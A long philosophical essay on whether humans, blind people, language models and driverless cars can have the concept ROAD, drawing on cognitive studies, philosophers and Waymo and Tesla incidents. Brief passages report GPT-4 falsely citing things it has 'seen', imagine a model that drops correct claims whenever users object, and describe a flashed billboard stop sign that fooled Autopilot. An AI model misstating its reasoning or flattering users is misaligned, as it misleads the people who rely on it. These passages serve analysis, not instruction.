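Researchers can study people born blind to find out how much human concepts depend on sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people the names of 30 animals on cards. Everyone sorted the cards into piles three times, once each by the animals' shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers worked out how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, and correlated the two groups' results. They also measured how far sighted people used the same few words to describe their piles.

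| Sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though sighted people find it easiest to put into words. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can work out that they have the skin of a mammal and roughly the shape of a bird. This doesn't work for colour, because polar bears, sheep and swans are all white and have little else in common.

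When the participants ranked 13 animals by size, the average orders of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individual blind people made fewer distinctions. Their agreement with a second sighted group of 35 was about 50 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the first sighted group. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an example from this study, in which both groups considered elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants considered bears larger than cows.

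In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about colour. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But they agreed with the sighted participants that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. Stop signs have to look the same everywhere so that people recognise them, while car buyers can choose almost any colour. The two groups also made similar inferences about invented objects.

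The blind participants in both studies had much of the deeper understanding of colour but were less reliable on facts about the colours of particular things. This is nearly the reverse of what Locke led people to expect. Marina Bedny, whose group ran the studies, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that on the common view a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. The results don't show that the participants knew what yellow looks like.

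### The same questions for a language model

Blind people can hear, touch and move, but a language model trained only on text can't. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to guess how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps only one object do its job.

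Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all guessed more colours for things that benefit from having many. A separate group rated how useful many colours would be for each thing, and these ratings correlated at 0.82 with the blind participants' guesses and at 0.84 with the sighted participants'. So blind people seem to infer what a thing looks like from what it is for. The typical blind participant's guesses correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a typical sighted participant. GPT-4's guesses correlated at about 0.5 with those of both the blind and the sighted participants.

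In a finer comparison, based on the difference in colours within each pair, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with the blind participants (0.60), but its agreement with the sighted ones (0.23) was too weak to distinguish from chance. This makes some sense if sighted people rely partly on memories of actual books and sweets. When GPT-4 had to explain its guess about the manual, it referred to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Its explanation copies the way sighted people talk, so it is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a causal theory of appearance or relies instead on a vast amount of text.

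In a broader study in 2025, Xu and colleagues compared how language models and people rated the same words on many features. The ratings matched best on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, such as how pleasant a thing is. They matched less well on sensory features and worst on motor ones, such as how much people use their hands or legs to interact with the thing. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on visual features. Sensory input therefore seems to affect what a model learns, even if better models have since narrowed the gap.

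### Looking at roads, travelling on them and closing them

These results have different implications for different parts of the concept ROAD. People born blind are most likely to lack the visual part, such as the grey surface and painted lines, but nobody thinks they lack the concept. According to *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people's judgements of similarity differ less for places, such as a swamp and a bay, than for birds or mammals. Roads are presumably more like places than animals in this respect.

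People who cannot see a road can still learn much of what sighted people learn by looking at it. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as size and shape "remappable" because people usually learn them through vision but can also learn them through touch and movement. It also describes brain scans in which imagined journeys and words for large objects activated the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, in both blind and sighted people.

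The comparison between a blind person and a language model fails when it comes to travel. A blind pedestrian knows roads from kerbs, slopes, traffic noise and the effort of walking, perhaps better than a sighted passenger does. A text-only model has only what people have written about these things, and Xu and colleagues found the poorest match on motor features. The fact that blind people manage without sight therefore doesn't show that a model can manage without any senses. A driverless car differs from both, because its training data include records of movement along actual roads.

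The legal side of the concept of a road hardly depends on the senses. Blind people, sighted people and language models all have to learn that a road is a public highway from what others say or write, or infer it from how people behave. If a model does badly on the law of roads, its lack of sight doesn't explain why.

### Lerchner's missing anchor

The participants in these studies were all conscious, so the results can't show whether a concept requires consciousness. Lerchner holds that it does, and his mapmaker argument depends on an agent that already has concepts. On his account, the concept RED is the stable core shared by a person's experiences of red things.

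A clustering program can also find a stable core by grouping similar data points and calculating their centre. Lerchner calls the result "merely a compressed address", a location in the model's space of numbers. He thinks a real concept needs something that all the grouped instances have in common for the thinker, and that for the concept of red, only the experience of red can provide it.

There is an obvious candidate for the experience shared by instances of RED, but it is hard to find one for ROAD. Driving a lorry across a frozen lake feels very different from walking down a country lane, while taxiing along a runway feels quite like driving on a motorway. If a shared experience determined what counts as a road, the runway would probably count and the ice road might not. A blind and a sighted pedestrian also experience the same road very differently, but when one tells the other that it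 is closed, they seem to be using the same concept.

Lerchner might answer that ROAD is built from simpler concepts, each with its own experience. He thinks the brain recombines concepts in this way when someone imagines a flying red whale. But it isn't obvious which experiences would combine to give "open to public traffic".

### Masi on meaning

Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience*, defends a similar view with a broader idea of experience. He distinguishes operational semantic competence, which a system shows by using words and data appropriately, from intrinsic understanding, in which symbols mean something to a subject. Cameras, bodies and human feedback can improve operational competence. But he argues that intrinsic understanding "plausibly requires phenomenal consciousness", in which he includes experiences of time, space, causality and the self as well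 as colours and pains.

One of Masi's examples is the drawing that people see either as a vase or as two faces. The ink stays the same while the meaning switches, so the meaning must come from the viewer's mind. That seems right, but it shows only that something in the viewer has to change. A network's internal state could also switch between "vase" and "faces" while its input stayed the same. Masi needs a separate reason to think that the change in the viewer has to be conscious.

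Masi also answers Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that training with human feedback can connect a model's states to the world. In *No Qualia?*, an earlier version of his paper, he replies that people then provide the connection, which moves the problem from the machine to the human brain without solving it. He's right that this leaves the human case unexplained. But children also learn many of their words from adults who already understand them, and what they learn is still their own.

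The earlier version relied partly on language models' mistakes, such as miscounting words or getting a sum wrong when an irrelevant sentence was added. These mistakes are risky evidence for Masi's thesis. If they showed that models lacked consciousness and therefore understanding, then models that stopped making them would be evidence against the thesis. But if a model could be perfectly competent and still understand nothing, as the distinction between operational and intrinsic meaning implies, its mistakes would not show whether it understands. The later version also makes a less confident claim. In the earlier one, general intelligence "can occur only if" a system has conscious experience, while in the later one it "could necessitate" an understanding closely tied to experience.

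### Where aboutness comes from

Both arguments draw on an older idea about intentionality, the way mental states are about things. Franz Brentano revived the term in the nineteenth century, and Edmund Husserl went on to study intentionality as a feature of conscious acts. The modern form of the idea, the theory of phenomenal intentionality, says that the basic kind of aboutness comes from experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended it in 2002, and Uriah Kriegel has developed it since.

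One argument for the theory concerns how people understand ambiguous sentences. "Visiting relatives can be boring" could be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. When a listener switches from one reading to the other, the sounds stay the same but the experience of hearing them changes. Horgan and Tienson take this to show that thoughts, as well as sensations, have a distinctive feel, and that this feel is closely connected to what the thought is about.

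Horgan and Tienson imagine a brain in a vat whose experiences exactly match those of someone driving to the coast. The brain has never been near a road, yet it seems to be thinking that there is a road ahead, and this thought is false because there isn't one. They infer that experience is enough to give a thought some content, but accept that which particular road someone is thinking of also depends on her surroundings.

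The theory's appeal is clearest in light of Putnam's relabelling argument. According to this argument, the truth of all our sentences doesn't determine whether "road" refers to roads or rivers. But to a driver, the road ahead doesn't look as if it could just as well be a river. If only experience determines what "road" refers to, a system without experience has no thoughts about roads.

But the example of the brain in a vat is less helpful than it seems, because a critic can say that the brain's thoughts are about roads only if it somehow acquired concepts from people who had dealt with roads, and that otherwise we are reading our own thoughts into it. A runway can also look like a road, so the driver needs to know what each is for to tell them apart, and it is much less clear that this knowledge has a feel of its own.

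### Sleepers, primes and mortgages

A lorry driver who believes the coast road is closed still believes it when she is fast asleep. Her belief involves the concept ROAD, although she isn't experiencing anything to do with roads. People also seem to work on problems without being aware of it, as when someone gives up planning a route and the answer comes to her later in the shower.

Defenders of the experience requirement have two answers. Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could become conscious, as the driver's belief will when she wakes up. Kriegel has proposed instead that unconscious states have content because an ideal interpreter would assign it to them in making sense of the person. The second answer weakens the defenders' position considerably, because if an interpreter can give content to states that nobody experiences, she could presumably do the same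 for a language model. Its states would then be about roads in the way that many of our own are.

Searle's answer is better for the sceptic because it allows the sleeping driver to keep her concept and still excludes a system that is never conscious. But the example does show that a concept isn't an experience that someone has whenever she uses it. The requirement has to be that she is the sort of being that has experiences, which differs considerably from Lerchner's view that each concept has an experience at its core.

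PRIME NUMBER raises a different problem, because no sensation distinguishes primes such as 7 and 7,919 from a number such as 9. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. MORTGAGE has no characteristic sensation either. One borrower may feel dread and another relief, and a bank clerk who feels nothing may understand mortgages better than either borrower.

Horgan and Tienson would answer that they never meant sensations. They could say that there is something it is like to grasp what a prime is, and that it differs from what it is like to grasp what an odd number is. Philosophers disagree about whether there are such experiences. Even if there are, they don't seem to determine which concept someone has. A student may have a vivid sense of understanding primes and still count 9 as one. We judge whether she has the concept by what she does with numbers,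 and we would correct her however clear it felt to her. A defender can still say that without any experience there would be nobody to understand or misunderstand, but this repeats the subject claim, and the example of PRIME NUMBER gives no independent support for it.

### Masley's functional account

We could judge a model's understanding as we judge a student's, by what it can do. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be in a given state, and access consciousness, which means information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley says that where understanding does need consciousness, it needs only access consciousness, which current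 models can have. He doesn't claim that they have phenomenal consciousness.

He blames the opposite view on "folk-Cartesianism", a picture of the mind as a package whose parts all need a conscious self to observe and manage them. He thinks that without this picture, saying that a machine understands is no stranger than saying that a forklift lifts things, although only people and animals used to lift. The word "computer" also applied to people first, as the name of a job.

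There is some evidence about access. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* (2026) reports on work by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply. The model printed only the numbers, but the researchers used a mathematical tool to read other words in its layers as it counted, including "countdown", "half way" and, at the end, "done". They argue that the part of the network where such words appear makes information available to the rest, like the "workspace" that one theory of consciousness posits in the brain. If ROAD appeared there and the rest of the network used it, the concept would be available in Block's sense.

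A sceptic can accept all this and still dispute Masley's comparison with a forklift. A machine that gets a load off the ground has lifted it, but a machine that only behaved as if it were in pain would not be in pain. The question is whether having a concept is more like lifting or more like being in pain. Sorting things under a concept and using it seem to be like lifting. Grasping the concept is harder to place, and Masley's comparison assumes that it is like lifting too. But the sceptic still has to explain what experience adds, beyond the experience itself, to a thinker who already sorts, infers, plans and corrects herself.

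The Intrinsic Perspective argues that language models aren't conscious but accepts much of Masley's side. It recommends granting that the models are intelligent and basing the case against their consciousness on other grounds. Someone who links concepts to consciousness can't separate intelligence from consciousness so easily, and must also show that computers have no experience. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, regards "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" as equally dubious.

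### Mary and the engineer on the ship

Some concepts plausibly require a particular experience. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

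Others think that Mary gains an ability to recognise and imagine red, or a new concept of something she already knew about under another description. We don't need to choose between these views here. In the room she could already say which wavelengths look red to people, which things are red and why stop signs are red, but she lacked the concept of how red looks. The same is probably true of the taste of coffee and the feel of a toothache.

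Mary would have much less trouble with roads. As *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out, her room contains black, white and grey, which many colour scientists count as colours, and she sees them with the same light-sensitive cells that would let her see red. A road is mostly grey with white lines, so she could learn roughly what one looks like from her television.

A closer test would remove only the experience of roads. Suppose an engineer who has lived on a ship since birth has read the traffic conventions, design manuals and accident reports, and designs roads for clients on land. She can explain why a deer track and a runway aren't roads, how thick an ice road must be to carry lorries, and what changes when the police close a motorway. When she first goes ashore, she learns how tarmac feels and how loud traffic is. It would be odd to say that she lacked the concept of a road until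 then, or that her earlier designs weren't for roads.

So having the concept ROAD doesn't seem to require experience of roads, though it may require some experience of moving around. The engineer has walked along decks and felt the ship move, and she can use this to imagine a journey by road. Someone who had never moved, or sensed anything move, might know that a road lets people travel between towns but have only a limited idea of what travelling is. But what this person lacks might be information about movement, which a driverless car's records contain, so we can't conclude from this example that movement has to be felt.

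The engineer's case also cannot show that a being with no experience at all could have the concept, because the engineer is conscious throughout. A sceptic can still hold that a thinker must have some kind of experience before it can have any concept. That claim is not specific to roads and applies just as much to PRIME NUMBER, where it is hardest to say what the experience would contribute.

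## Purposes, rules and use

The engineer on the ship has never travelled on a road, but she knows what roads are for, and this seems to matter more to her concept than how a road looks or feels. Several critics of AI start from the same observation. They hold that a strip of ground is a road because of what people do with it and the rules they accept about it, and that a computer can't learn these from a record of the strip.

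### The key in Ulam's pocket

The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota (1997) remembers his colleague Stanislaw Ulam in *The barrier of meaning*, an essay first published in 1986. Mitchell took the title of her workshop report from Rota's question of whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Patrick Durusau's blog post *The Barrier of Meaning* (2014) quotes the conversation behind the question. Ulam proposed writing a dictionary with definitions so explicit that a programmer could use them. He took a key from his pocket and said that someone who didn't already know how people use keys could never tell it was a key by staring at it. Then he pointed to a man in a passing car and asked how Rota could tell that this was a passenger and not just a man.

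Ulam's answer was that words like "key" and "passenger" describe a role that depends on a context. He thought that people always perceive such roles, while cameras register only objects, so that machines built to see by imitating cameras were bound to fail. Applied to roads, the argument goes like this:

1. Whether a strip is a road depends on what people use it for and what they allow there.
2. A record of the strip's appearance contains neither.
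3. So nobody could get the concept of a road from such records alone.

The runway supports both premises, since it looks like a road and isn't one. But the conclusion applies only to data that records just appearance. Ulam said that one needs familiarity with how people use keys, and a film of someone unlocking a door records a use. Even the Cityscapes pictures came with more than appearances, because the annotators used their knowledge of what roads are for when they labeled the ground where cars usually drive as road.

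Ulam also seems to have exaggerated when he said that people always perceive a role. An archaeologist can study the shape of a bronze object for years without any idea what it was for. A key is still a key after the house it opened has been demolished.

### What a strip allows and what it counts as

The psychologist James Gibson, who coined the word "affordance" for what an environment allows a particular animal to do, would have disagreed with Ulam about how much a camera misses. As a lake freezes, its ice can support a hare long before it can support a lorry. The affordance depends on both the ice and the creature, but not on whether the creature notices it or wants to cross. Gibson argued in 1979 that the light reaching a moving animal carries information about affordances, so the animal can perceive them directly. If he was right, a moving camera could pick up much of what makes a strip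 of ground good for a particular vehicle to travel on, such as its width, slope and firmness.

Gibson's own example of a postbox shows the difficulty. He said that, for people who live in a community with a postal service, a postbox affords posting a letter. But a postbox that the service no longer empties may reflect light in exactly the same way. A runway affords driving as well as any road does, but people have decided that it isn't a road.

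Searle, of the Chinese room, gave an account of such decisions in 1995. He distinguished brute facts, such as a strip's being six metres wide, from institutional facts, such as its being a public highway. Institutional facts have the form

X counts as Y in context C

and they hold because people collectively accept them. Searle imagined a tribe that builds a wall round its territory. The wall gradually crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but people still treat it as a boundary and stay on their own side. The plastic barriers across a closed motorway work in much the same way. A lorry could flatten them, and drivers stop because of what the barriers mean. The status of a public highway likewise brings rights and duties, such as the public's right to pass and an authority's duty to make repairs.

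Even a complete description of the tarmac would include none of this. But people can't see it in the tarmac either. They learn it from signs, maps and remarks, and a machine could receive records of those. Searle would say that a machine can't be among those whose acceptance makes the strip a highway. He may be right, but an outsider can still find out what others accept. An anthropologist, for example, can learn which paths a village treats as sacred without treating them as sacred herself.

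### Dreyfus on what matters to a driver

Martin Heidegger thought that people first meet things as equipment, which makes sense only together with other equipment and the purposes it serves. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this idea against AI in *What Computers Can't Do*. One of Heidegger's examples was the direction signal on a car. The driver uses the signal, and so do the people outside who stop or give way. The signal gets its meaning from the whole arrangement of vehicles and traffic regulations, so someone who knew only that a small arm moved or a lamp lit up would not know what it was.

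Dreyfus's main concern was how a computer could tell which facts matter. The weight of a chess piece has no bearing on the next move, but it might matter to a manufacturer of chess sets. An example from the philosopher Charles Taylor makes the problem harder. A man who bets on horses reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother has died, and for once he bets against what past results suggest. People often do badly after a bereavement, but this fact bears on so many activities that nobody would have filed it under horse racing. Dreyfus argued that a computer must either store and check an endless number of facts or leave some out and occasionally miss the one that decides the race. The man avoids this dilemma because he wants to pick a winner, and that interest already makes the dangers to his bet stand out.

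On this view, more rules wouldn't help, because the computer would need further rules for deciding when each rule applies. Dreyfus quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that traffic regulations permit and forbid certain actions but don't try to guide every movement of drivers and pedestrians. Wittgenstein thought an "ideal" code that did so would make no sense. Drivers manage without one, presumably because they know what the regulations are for.

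One could also give the computer a list of goals. The pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe had objected that "a man has values while a machine has objectives", and Dreyfus tried to explain the difference by arguing that someone must specify a machine's objectives in advance, while human concerns become only as specific as the situation requires. A driver who wants to get home safely doesn't need a prior ranking of fog, loose gravel and a ball rolling out between parked cars.

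These arguments were a strong objection to the programs of 1972, which depended on facts and rules written by programmers, but they are much weaker against trained networks. Dreyfus thought further progress in speech recognition unlikely, and he was wrong. A language model's weights let every word in a passage affect the answer, so it can connect the bereavement with the race without searching a filing system for facts about jockeys, and although nobody has filed the two together. Facts may still be relevant only in light of some purpose, but a network can apparently learn which facts people with that purpose treat as relevant.

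Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, accepts part of this reply. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players using patterns that nobody could have written down, which shows that computers can handle unspoken knowledge. But Fjelland regards Go as an idealised world, and he revives Dreyfus's argument, putting it as "computers are not in the world". They don't grow up, belong to a culture or act.

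Fjelland particularly emphasizes causes. Correlation is symmetric, so a learner who knows only that barriers and empty carriageways go together can't tell whether the barriers keep the traffic away or workers put up barriers where there is no traffic. To find out, someone has to move a barrier and see what happens. Fjelland thinks computers can't do this. But a driverless car does act, and its sensors record how the car behind responds when it brakes. Text also contains many reports of what happened when people moved things. If being in the world means acting and registering the effects, the car is in the world to some extent. If it means growing up among people and sharing their needs, the car is not, and Fjelland needs to explain why the concept of a road requires that.

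### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland gave an explanation of this kind in 1979, when he wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He later connected this with commitment to a standard. Suppose a driver's map shows a road where she can see only a lake. Something must be wrong, so she checks the map, looks again, or gives up a belief about where she is. If she did not care whether she was right, she would hardly be claiming that there was a road at all. Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in 2019. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) summarises Smith's view as the claim that computers can reckon but are incapable of judgment.

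In 1986, the computer scientist Terry Winograd and his co-author Fernando Flores argued that computers lack commitment to other people. The Rutgers course notes *Creativity And Commitment* quote their view that understanding means committing oneself to a dialogue in which new distinctions can emerge. The notes also mention DOCTOR, an early program that answered people by rearranging their own words. Told "I am swallowing poison", it would reply "How long have you been swallowing poison?" Winograd and Flores concluded that a computer "can never enter into a commitment", though it can convey the commitments of its designers.

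DOCTOR's reply came from a fixed list of patterns, and a current language model would very likely recognise an emergency, so the claim about commitment cannot rest on this example. The claim is plausible if it is about responsibility, which lies with a machine's operator, as it did for the speed camera. But three-year-olds have many concepts even though nobody holds them to contracts.

According to Woodward's *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla*, the French philosopher Raymond Ruyer mocked people in the 1950s who feared that machines would replace humanity. Ruyer wrote that such people imagine cars will first steer themselves, then follow a road while the owner stays at home, then choose among roads that a guidebook calls scenic, and finally explore and decide for themselves which roads are scenic. He called these fears "entirely childish". Woodward takes his point to be that a car could never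 want to go for a drive to enjoy the view, and that human purposes come at the beginning and the end of whatever the machine does.

Cars have since done several of the things on Ruyer's list, but his remark about purposes may still be right. It is less clear that the remark matters for the concept ROAD. A bus driver who hates his route follows the road only to get other people where they are going, and he still knows that it is a road. Perhaps someone who had never enjoyed a view couldn't fully understand "scenic", but following a road, choosing one and noticing that it is closed don't seem to require enjoyment.

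Apathy is a difficult case for the view that concepts require caring. Illness can leave a person with no wish to go anywhere and little interest in whether her beliefs are true, yet she still knows what a road is. A defender of Haugeland can answer that she cared once, or that she is still the kind of creature that cares. But then caring about roads is a background condition for having the concept, and it needn't be present whenever someone uses it.

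### An argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from mathematics, which they defended in a 2022 book and restate in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They contrast systems whose behaviour can be captured by equations, such as most machines, with complex systems, such as organisms, markets and the weather. In a complex system, parts come and go, the ways they interact change, energy flows in from outside, and small differences can grow into large ones.

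Complex systems are also non-ergodic, which means roughly that the average over many cases can differ from what happens in one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a simple example from Ole Peters, a physicist who works on economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round:

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

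But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, so her money changes each round by a factor of

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

If she starts with £100, she will have about 52 pence after 100 rounds, although the average over all possible players is more than £13,000. They add that real complex systems are much less regular than this.

A network's success in training predicts its later success only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails for human behaviour and the surroundings people live in. Simon reconstructs the larger argument of their book as two arguments, in his own words. One concerns how people get by:

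1. Some complex systems are impossible to model accurately enough on a computer.
2. People cope.
3. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by accurately modelling some of those systems.
4. So our brains aren't computers.

The other concerns copying a brain:

1. Some complex systems are impossible to model accurately enough on a computer.
2. Our brains are such systems.
3. If nobody can model a brain accurately enough, nobody can emulate one on a computer.
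4. If nobody can emulate our brains on a computer, they aren't computers.
5. So our brains aren't computers.

For the sake of argument, Simon grants the premise that both arguments share, and also that our brains are such systems. He attacks the other premises. His reply to the argument from coping also fits into a few lines:

1. "Coping" means either doing as well as someone with accurate models could do, or just getting by.
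2. In the demanding sense, people don't cope.
3. In the modest sense, a computer might cope too, without accurate models.
4. So the fact that people cope doesn't show that their brains aren't computers.

Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Similarly, drivers don't predict what every other car will do. They keep a gap, a rule that works for many things the car in front might do and that a programmer can easily write down.

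Simon responds to the argument from copying by distinguishing between reproducing one particular brain and producing something of the same general kind. The SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine, couldn't reproduce all of a human drummer's fine timing, but people made music with it. Similarly, a computer might be intelligent even if it couldn't duplicate anyone's brain.

These replies seem right, though they show only that the arguments fail, not that a computer could do everything a person does. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, adds that Landgrebe and Smith at most rule out the kinds of mathematical model we know. He also quotes their demand that driverless cars have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", a standard human drivers have never met. Rapaport suggests counting serious accidents instead.

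Landgrebe and Smith (2026) predict that machines won't cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training material. This is too strong as stated, because almost any long conversation contains such sequences. Their claim that good results in training don't guarantee good results in unfamiliar conditions is more defensible. They contrast this with people, who they say can respond suitably to a new situation without preparation. People sometimes can, but a driver who meets black ice for the first time may well brake hard and skid.

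The argument is in any case only loosely connected to the concept of a road, since someone can know what a road is and be very bad at predicting traffic. Having the concept does require some ability to handle new cases, such as an ice road encountered for the first time, and how well a given system does this is an empirical question.

### Stopped buses, dark lights and a billboard

Driverless cars provide some evidence. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, published a comparison of its cars with human drivers, based on 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven with no one at the wheel by January of that year. They reported that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes in which someone appeared to be seriously injured. These are the company's own calculations. The crash reports that American regulators require can't be used to calculate an independent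 rate, because they don't include the total distance driven. If the comparison is even roughly right, a car can drive fairly safely without the kind of proof that Landgrebe and Smith ask for. Its safety doesn't show that it has the concept ROAD, since quick reactions and good sensors prevent many crashes by themselves.

The cars' mistakes are more informative, especially when a car could see well enough and still did the wrong thing. In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped near such a bus, then drove round the front of it while children were getting off. The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation in October. Waymo said that the car couldn't see the lights or the sign from where it was, so sight played a part. But the school district in Austin, Texas,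 reported about twenty other violations that school year, including several after Waymo told it that the software had been fixed. In December Waymo issued a formal recall, a software update for about 3,000 cars.

It is right to stop and then drive carefully round a stationary delivery van, but wrong to do the same with a school bus, because children may be about to cross. That is why the law requires drivers to obey the bus's lights and sign. A car could recognise the bus, the lights and the children and still miss the connection between them. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept of a road or a bus. Usually they know the rule and are in a hurry, or they weren't paying attention. Explaining the taxi's mistake would require knowing what its software had registered and what it did with the information.

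On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and some Waymo taxis stopped at the dark junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service. It later explained that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and these came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo then changed the software so that cars would receive information about power cuts and proceed more readily.

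The cars had the correct rule for a dark traffic light. They caused a jam because they habitually asked for confirmation, which makes sense when one light fails but not when hundreds do. This is close to Dreyfus's point that rules don't determine when to apply them. A human driver who knew why she was supposed to check would probably have stopped checking after the first few junctions. But the engineers needed only a few days to find a remedy, which was to give the cars one more piece of information.

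In 2020 Ben Nassi and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, inserted a picture of a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for less than half a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped for it. In a sense the car recognised the sign correctly, because the picture did show a stop sign. But a stop sign has authority over drivers only if somebody entitled to put it there has done so to control that road. That authority is one of Searle's institutional facts. The researchers' remedy was a set of additional networks that check a sign's surroundings, surface, depth and reflected light for clues that usually accompany a genuine sign. People rely on similar clues but can also go beyond them, for instance by working out that a genuine-looking sign in a shop doorway must be for sale.

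In each case people who understood the purpose of a rule noticed the mistake and changed or proposed to change the system. A sceptic will say that only the people understood the purpose. The best way to test this would be to try the corrected cars in situations where the rule has the same purpose but the scene looks different. For example, a teacher with her hand raised could lead children across the road from a hired coach with no flashing lights. A car that waited for them without special training would be responding to more than the equipment on a yellow bus.

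### Learning other people's purposes

If a road depends on human purposes, a machine might still learn those purposes from the traces they leave. Driving records show vehicles using roads but not deer tracks, and leaving a motorway before the barriers. A learner can look for goals that would explain such behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many different goals fit the same behaviour. Even complete indifference fits, since someone with no preferences has no reason to act differently. The learner therefore needs an inductive bias here too. Text reduces the uncertainty, because people write down why they build and close roads. In Hauptman and colleagues' study of everyday objects, the text-only GPT-4 guessed fairly well which ones need many colours to serve their purpose.

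Some purposes may be too obvious for anyone to mention. Dreyfus quotes Wittgenstein's observation that the aspects of things most important to us are hidden by their familiarity. Hardly anyone writes, for example, that a road is still there at night when nobody is using it. But people constantly act on such assumptions, so a system that learns from behaviour as well as text has a reasonable chance of picking them up. Dreyfus imagined a Martian who shares no human purposes and can't sort what matters on earth from what doesn't. The Martian's task would be much less hopeless if it could watch a billion journeys and read what the travellers said about them. It might then know exactly what roads are for but still have no use for them itself. The argument from stakes depends on this difference between knowing a purpose and sharing it, which learning from traces of human activity can't remove.

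People also rely on one another for much of what their concepts mean. Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech, called this the division of linguistic labour. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts. He imagined a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. He seems to have had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and personal history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. There the same remark would express a different belief, which might be true. So what the man believes depends partly on how other people use the word.

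Few drivers could say what makes a strip of land a public highway. They leave that to lawyers and can still think about public highways. A partial grasp of the institutional side of roads doesn't disqualify a machine either, provided it can defer as people do. That condition may be hard to meet. In Burge's example, a patient accepts his doctor's correction about arthritis because he thinks the doctor knows more about it. A language model that withdrew a correct statement whenever a user objected wouldn't be deferring to expertise. Deference also can't explain how the concept of a road began. Somebody had to want to get somewhere for the concept to arise, but it doesn't follow that everyone who acquires it later must want the same.

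The last reply is that some machines already have goals. Suppose engineers train a driving program in simulation, where it earns one point for every 100 metres towards its destination and loses 1,000 points for a collision. Training changes the program's weights to raise its total score. Afterwards, the car will turn back from a closed bridge and keep trying other routes until it arrives. Knowing where the car is going helps to predict what it will do next, much as it does with a human driver.

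The philosopher Anders Søgaard made a similar suggestion, describing a machine with a radio and a camera that could learn what words refer to. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) object in *Why machines do not understand* that he has merely assumed the machine has a will. Watanabe would add that somebody else chose the driving program's goal. But people didn't choose hunger or fear either, which evolution gave them, so a goal chosen by somebody else could still be one's own.

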